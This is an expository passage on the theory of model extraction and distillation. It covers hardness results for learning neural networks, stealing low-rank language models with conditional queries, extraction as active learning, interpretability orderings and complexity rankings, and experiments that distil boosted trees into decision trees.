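In 2022, it was still unknown how hard it is to extract networks without special conditions when their depth falls between one hidden layer and the depths proved hard. Settling this appears to require knowing how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function, an old problem in circuit complexity. The hardness result does not show that trained networks with six hidden layers are difficult to extract, because ordinary training does not aim to produce pseudorandom functions.

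*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves, under a cryptographic assumption about noisy periodic signals, that networks with one hidden layer can be hard to learn from examples whose labels have a small amount of Gaussian noise. The result does not cover learners that choose their queries. Chen, Klivans and Meka suggest that adding the right kind of noise to a service's answers could make extraction provably hard. Independent noise on every answer would be a weak defence, because a learner could repeat a query and average the results.

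### Language models of low rank

A language model usually returns a random continuation of a text, so its answers are noisy. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) treats a language model as a probability distribution over strings of T symbols. In a conditional query, the learner supplies the beginning of a string and receives one continuation, sampled from the model's distribution given that beginning. This is close to what a text-completion service provides. Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang introduced these queries in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023).

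The rank of a language model is defined using a table for each length t, with a column for every beginning of that length and a row for every continuation. Each entry is the probability of the continuation given the beginning. The rank is the largest number of linearly independent columns in any of these tables. If the rank is S, then for each length, at most S well-chosen beginnings are enough to express the probabilities after every other beginning as a weighted sum. L* similarly identifies states by comparing how different beginnings continue. Hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model in which each symbol depends on a hidden state, have rank no greater than their number of states.

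Low rank alone does not make a model easy to learn from random samples. Suppose a model outputs 100 coin flips and then a final bit. The final bit is 1 if the flips in k secret positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, except that it is wrong 10% of the time. The rank is only 2, because the past affects the future only through whether the number of 1s so far in the secret positions is odd or even. But finding the secret positions from random samples is the noisy parity problem, which theorists believe is hard.

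With conditional queries, this model is easy to learn. The learner fixes the first 100 bits to 0 and samples the final bit 21 times, then does the same with each of the 100 bits set to 1 in turn. Each sample has fresh noise, so the majority answer for each setting is wrong with a probability below two in a million. After 2,121 queries, the learner knows which bits are secret with near certainty.

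Liu and Moitra prove that conditional queries are enough to learn any low-rank model. With probability 1 − η, their algorithm outputs a distribution that differs from the model's by at most η in the probability of any event. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the rank, the alphabet size, the length T and 1/η. The learner can then generate any number of strings without further queries.

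For each length, the algorithm first selects a small set of reference beginnings so that every other beginning can be written as a weighted sum of them with moderate weights. To generate text, it represents the current string as such a sum, uses the reference beginnings' probabilities to choose the next symbol, and computes new weights for the longer string. Small estimation errors can compound at every step. If each step doubled the error, 100 steps would increase it by a factor of about 10^30.

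Earlier work avoided this problem by assuming a property that not all low-rank models have. Liu and Moitra instead correct the representation after every symbol by solving an optimisation problem that finds the closest valid distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This correction does not increase error measured by that divergence, though it can increase error under other common measures. The copy therefore does more computation per symbol but has lower error.

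*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) cites this as a theoretical result that any language model of low rank can be stolen. However, modern language models probably do not have low rank in the exact sense. Suppose each prompt asks the model to repeat a different 20-bit string, and the model repeats each string correctly more than half the time. The model then puts most of its probability on a different continuation for each prompt. The columns for these prompts are therefore linearly independent, so the rank is at least 2^20, or about a million. This bound grows exponentially with string length.

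Ordinary text rarely requires copying random strings, so a low-rank model might still approximate a language model well on typical inputs. But the theorem assumes that the source has low rank exactly and that the learner can sample directly from the source distribution. A commercial service may add hidden instructions, filter answers or change the sampling probabilities, and the learner would then at best recover the service's behaviour, including those changes.

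### Extraction as active learning

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. In some versions it chooses from samples of D. In query synthesis it can create any input, as can someone with query access to a commercial model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that any query-synthesis algorithm is therefore also an extraction method with the same number of queries and the same probability of success.

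These extraction results fix the error measure in advance and assume no knowledge of D. For functions of bits, the measure might be the error on uniformly random inputs. An extraction that succeeds by this measure may therefore still give a poor copy on realistic inputs.

Active learning can recover a halfspace from fewer labeled examples than random sampling requires. A halfspace classifies an input by whether a weighted sum of its coordinates is positive. With one coordinate, it reduces to a threshold on a line. Finding the threshold to within 1% takes on the order of 100 random examples, but 7 queries with binary search. For d coordinates, one algorithm needed about 2d log(1/ε) queries in experiments, where ε is the permitted distance between the true and recovered weight vectors.

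Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimated that extracting most halfspaces would cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices, or 900 queries at $0.0001 each. The cost rose to $3.65, or 36,500 queries, when the service gave random wrong answers with a fixed small probability. A defence that chose its wrong answers according to the query worked better against active learners, but ordinary learning from random inputs defeated it. The researchers concluded that a service may have to give up some accuracy to prevent extraction.

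The amount of information in each answer also matters. At the time, services from Google and Microsoft returned confidence scores for neural networks, and for decision trees they identified the leaf that an input reached. For the tree in the running example, knowing the leaf would distinguish six cases, while the output distinguishes only two. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of d inputs into a probability, has d + 1 parameters. Each query that returns an exact confidence score gives one linear equation in those parameters, so 101 queries determine a model with 100 inputs. Labels alone give at most one bit each and can only narrow down the parameters.

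*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) questions how far the connection with active learning explains successful extractions. Model extraction studies have reported copying a multilayer perceptron with around a thousand queries and a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews with around two thousand. Research on active learning reports weaker results in similar settings. The paper attributes most of the difference to the data the extractors already had, and recommends testing extraction with little or no such data.

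A rough count supports this explanation for BERT. Two thousand answers of two 32-bit scores each contain at most 128,000 bits, while even the smaller standard version of BERT has about 110 million parameters. Most of the information in an accurate copy must therefore come from elsewhere, such as public pre-trained weights.

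## What distillation says about interpretability

Most work on tree extraction assumes that small trees are readable and neural networks are not. Boix-Adserà suggests deriving such comparisons from distillation instead. If a polynomial-time algorithm distils every model in a class F into a model in a class G, then F counts as at least as interpretable as G, because anyone with a model from F can convert it and read the result.

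### An ordering of model classes

For this to be an ordering, distillation has to be transitive, meaning that if F distils into G and G into H, then F distils into H. Suppose one algorithm turns f into g with error at most ε1, except with probability δ1, and another turns g into h with error at most ε2, except with probability δ2. Wherever h differs from f, either g differs from f or h differs from g. So if both steps succeed, h differs from f with error at most ε1 + ε2, and the probability that either step fails is at most δ1 + δ2. The total time stays polynomial because the first algorithm runs in polynomial time and so can only output a g of polynomial size.

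The proof doesn't support the sample count in the printed lemma. That count is the larger of the two steps' counts, which would mean using the same samples for both steps. The second guarantee applies to a source model that doesn't depend on the samples, but g depends on the first set. Using fresh samples for the second step fixes the proof, and the total is then the sum of the two counts.

Agnostic distillation is not transitive. Boix-Adserà states this without an example, but one follows from the hardness of finding small trees. Let F be the networks that compute trees with at most s nodes, let G contain only the constant 0, and let H be the trees with at most s nodes.

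- Agnostic distillation from F into G is trivial, because G contains only one model.
- Agnostic distillation from G into H is trivial, because one of the trees always outputs 0.
- Agnostic distillation from F into H is NP-hard for general distributions.

In the running example, going through G produces a tree that is wrong on half of all coin-flip inputs, even though H contains an exact copy of the network.

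An ordinary distillation followed by an agnostic one works. The first step returns a g with error at most ε1 against f, so if the best model in H has error e against f, it has error at most e + ε1 against g. The second step returns an h with error at most e + ε1 + ε2 against g, and so at most e + 2ε1 + ε2 against f.

So far the ordering covers only a few classes, linked by the algorithms for juntas and trees.

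| Source class | Target class | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| networks that compute k-juntas | k-juntas, as a list of bits and a truth table | polynomial in d, 2^k and the network's size | none |
| k-juntas | trees of depth k with 2^k leaves | polynomial in d and 2^k | none |
| networks that compute trees and meet the linear representation assumption | trees of the same size and depth | polynomial for coin-flip inputs, with a further dependence on 2^r for other distributions | at most ε |

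In the second row, the tree tests the k bits in the same order on every path, and its leaves hold the values from the truth table. By transitivity, networks that compute k-juntas also distil into trees.

Converting trees into juntas takes much more time and memory. A tree of depth 5 can test 31 different bits, and a truth table for 31 bits has about 2 billion entries.

By this definition, a network that computes a junta is as interpretable as the junta, even though nobody can read the network's weights. That is reasonable if interpretability means being able to get a readable version efficiently. But the ordering only compares classes, so someone still has to decide that trees or juntas are readable. It also ignores polynomial increases in size. The tree in the running example has 11 nodes, but building a tree from its truth table gives one with 63.

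### Ranking models by how hard they are to explain

Another approach ranks models by how hard it is to answer questions about them. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call one class more interpretable than another with respect to a question if answering it is in a strictly lower complexity class. They mainly study three questions, which the running example can illustrate with the input of 100 ones, whose output is 1:

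- What is the smallest number of bits that must change to change the output? The answer is two, for example bits 58 and 90.
- What is the smallest sufficient reason, meaning a set of bits whose values guarantee the output whatever the other bits are? Bits 3 and 58 are enough, and no single bit is.
- If only some bits are fixed, how many of the possible inputs have output 1? With bit 3 fixed at 1, three quarters of them do.

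These questions are local because they start from a fully or partly specified input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares them with global versions that cover all inputs. The table combines results from both papers. coNP-complete problems are as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true under every assignment, and #P-complete problems are as hard as counting the assignments that make a formula true. Σ2p is one level above NP and coNP.

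| Question | Trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that alter the output | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason for one input | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ2p-complete |
| Smallest set of bits sufficient for all inputs | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions with output 1 | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

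Neural networks are never easier to analyze here than trees or linear models, which fits the common view that they are hard to interpret. Neither trees nor linear models are easier for every task. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier in a linear model, because each bit contributes separately to the sum and the reason consists of the bits that contribute most to the output. In a tree, the effect of one bit depends on the others, so finding the smallest reason can require searching many combinations. Counting is easier in a tree, because each leaf covers a known number of inputs.

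The global question in the third row is which bits a model depends on. For the running example, the answer is bits 3, 17, 42, 58 and 90. Bassan and colleagues prove that the minimal set of such bits is unique, so an algorithm can discard unnecessary bits one by one in any order. For a tree, the algorithm checks a set by comparing pairs of leaves with different outputs. In a linear model, a bit with a small weight matters only if some setting of the other bits brings the sum close enough to the threshold. Deciding whether such a setting exists is a form of the subset-sum problem.

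A single input, by contrast, can have a huge number of minimal reasons. For a neuron that outputs 1 when at least 51 of 101 bits are 1, any set of 51 bits is a minimal reason for its output on the all-ones input, so there are about 2 × 10^29 of them.

The third row is consistent with the fast junta algorithm, which finds the relevant bits of a network with a few hundred queries, because that algorithm assumes the network depends on at most k bits. Without this assumption, it would also have to prove that no other bit ever affects the output, which is the coNP-complete part.

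Barceló and colleagues also use a finer measure of complexity to compare networks of different depths. Under standard assumptions and with limited weight precision, 6-layer networks are more interpretable than 36-layer networks for the fewest-changes question. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) is about the complexity of explaining ensembles.

The ranking depends on which questions one picks, and Barceló and colleagues call for a notion of interpretability that does not depend on this choice. Exact distillation partly provides one. If F distils exactly and quickly into G, then every question with a fast algorithm for G also has a fast algorithm for F, which first converts the model and then answers the question.

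Trees and linear models are also incomparable under both approaches. No small tree closely matches the 101-bit neuron on random inputs, and no linear model can compute the exclusive or of two bits, although a tree with three tests can.

But the connection fails when distillation is only approximate. Suppose a network computes the tree in the running example except on the all-ones input, where it outputs 0. The tree's error on coin-flip inputs is 2^−100. The tree outputs 1 whenever bits 3 and 58 are both 1, but this isn't a sufficient reason for the network to output 1, because a sufficient reason must hold for every input, however rare.

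### Rare inputs and shifted distributions

A PAC guarantee limits only the total error on D. If the source model behaves unusually on inputs with total probability 0.001, there is a 74% chance (0.999^300) that 300 samples include none of them. It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even then, an algorithm can get all of these inputs wrong and still meet an error bound of ε = 0.01. A system that handles a million inputs a day would receive about 1,000 of them.

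The error can also be concentrated in one part of the tree. With coin-flip inputs, a leaf at depth 5 receives 1/32 of the inputs. If the tree's total error is 1% and all of it falls in this leaf, the leaf is wrong 32% of the time. A reader who relies on a single path therefore needs to know the error on that path as well as the overall error.

If the distribution changes from D to D′, the original guarantee extends to D′ only if the two distributions are related. If no input is more than c times as likely under D′ as under D, the error under D′ is at most cε. Without such a limit, the error can be as high as 1. Suppose a network computes the tree in the running example but also outputs 1 whenever ten further bits are all 1. On coin-flip inputs, the tree is wrong about once in 2,000 cases. If those ten bits are always 1 and the rest are coin flips, the tree is wrong half the time.

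Boix-Adserà leaves open how to define distillation under distribution shift. Checking whether an existing tree still matches the source model after a shift is easier, because the source model can label any new input. If the two agree on all 300 fresh samples from the new distribution D′, then with 95% confidence the tree's error under D′ is at most 1%.

### Different trees from different samples

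Two runs of PAC-distillation on different samples can return different trees. If both trees have error at most ε, they disagree on at most 2ε of the inputs, so their outputs are similar, but their tests can be quite different. In the running example, the tree can test bit 42 before bit 17, and bit 90 before bit 58, without changing any output, so the order of these tests has no meaning, although a reader might attach one to it. Four different trees with 11 nodes are therefore equally correct. If random variation in the samples decides both orders, two runs return the same tree only a quarter of the time.

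When the target class contains no good copy of the source model, distilled models can differ even in their outputs. Two trees that each have an error of 15% can disagree with each other on 30% of inputs.

Near-ties between tests can also make trees unstable. Suppose a program has to choose between two tests for the root. One agrees with the source model on 75% of inputs and the other on 74%, and the two tests disagree with each other on half of all inputs. If the program picks whichever test agrees with the source model on more samples, it needs about 13,500 samples to choose the better one in 95% of runs. With 1,000 samples, the minimum that TREPAN used at each node, it chooses the better one only about two thirds of the time. If the gap is 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, the program needs about 1.35 million samples to reach 95%. The choice hardly affects accuracy, but a different root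 can change every test below it.

Boix-Adserà cites two earlier studies of this problem, by Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) and by Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022). They show that, in practice, independent samples must contain a significant amount of data to lead consistently to the same model. The 2022 study treats choosing between candidate models as testing many hypotheses at once, and bounds the number of samples in terms of the complexity of the model classes.

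### Extracting trees in practice

Bastani, Kim and Bastani extracted trees from other models in 2017. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, Breiman and Shang's born-again trees (1996) and the trees of Zhou, Zhou and Hooker all rely on generated inputs. Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues note in *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees* (2026) that the number of generated inputs is typically huge. Their method generates no inputs and instead starts with an ordinary decision tree, which it corrects whenever the tree disagrees with the source model.

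The source model is a boosted tree, a collection of trees whose leaves hold numbers. It outputs 1 if the numbers for an input add up to more than zero. In the paper's example, a boosted tree approves a loan only if the applicant earns more than 30,000 and has a permanent job. The initial decision tree also approves two other groups:

- applicants who earn between 20,000 and 30,000 and have a permanent job;
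- applicants who earn more than 30,000 and have repaid an earlier loan, but have no permanent job.

When someone from the first group applies, the two models disagree. The method finds a reason for the boosted tree's rejection, which is that the applicant earns no more than 30,000. It turns this reason into a rule and changes every path of the decision tree that conflicts with the rule. The new tree rejects everyone in the first group, including people it has not seen. It continues to get the second group wrong until someone from that group applies.

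The boosted tree satisfies each rule on every possible input, so a correction never introduces a new disagreement. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, and an error it fixed can come back later. But corrections can make the tree much larger, because a rule may add several tests to a path. In the worst case, a decision tree equivalent to the boosted tree has exponential size.

Audemard and colleagues tested the method on 13 data sets. They trained the boosted trees on 70% of the data and used the other 30% both to find disagreements and to measure fidelity. The table gives median results for six of the data sets, over ten initial trees whose depth they had tuned for accuracy.

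| Data set | Accuracy, initial tree | Accuracy, boosted tree | Fidelity, initial tree | Nodes, initial tree | Nodes, corrected tree | Fidelity, retrained tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 87.5% | 88.0% | 90.8% | 408 | 9,322 | 94.0% |
| biodegradation | 81.8% | 84.7% | 86.8% | 30 | 57,826 | 76.3% |
| contraceptive | 68.4% | 73.9% | 82.6% | 24 | 1,200 | 86.2% |
| compas | 68.3% | 69.3% | 93.3% | 63 | 193 | 92.0% |
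| breast-tumor | 52.7% | 53.5% | 66.3% | 148 | 603 | 84.9% |
| cnae | 96.1% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 41 | 65 | 99.7% |

The corrected trees had a fidelity of 100% on every data set, but only because the corrections continued until no disagreement was left in the test data. On fresh data, a corrected tree must agree with the boosted tree at least as often as the initial tree did, but the experiments do not show how much more often.

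Because the corrected tree agrees perfectly with the boosted tree on the test data, it is also equally accurate there. On the biodegradation data, correction raised accuracy by about three percentage points but increased the tree from 30 nodes to 57,826, far too many for a person to read. Across all 13 data sets, the corrected trees had between 65 and 57,826 nodes, with a median of 266. When the initial trees had no depth limit, the range was 79 to 76,331. The retrained trees stayed much smaller. The paper suggests alternating corrections with steps that shrink the tree, but finding a tree of nearly the smallest size is NP-hard.

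The result also depends on which disagreements come up and which reason the method finds for each. If the method stops early, different choices can produce very different trees. The order of the corrections does not affect the final outputs if the method corrects every disagreement and always derives the same rule from the same input.

An older method for converting a whole forest into a single tree produced even larger trees. Audemard and colleagues ran the fast version of Born-Again Tree Ensembles, published by Vidal and Schiffer in 2020, on random forests of ten shallow trees. It finished within four hours on only two data sets, producing trees of 281,752 and 7,806,968 nodes. The comparison is not direct, because the other results started from boosted trees.

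A tree that nobody can read may still be useful, because a computer can answer questions about it quickly. Audemard and colleagues computed sufficient reasons from which no bit can be dropped, which is easier for trees than finding the smallest reason. On the bank data, working directly from the boosted tree exceeded the 180-second limit for 54 of 100 inputs and took 102 seconds on average for the rest. Working from the corrected tree took 0.62 seconds, after about 40 seconds to build it. However, these reasons are for the corrected tree's output and may not hold for the boosted tree, because the two can still disagree on inputs outside the test data.
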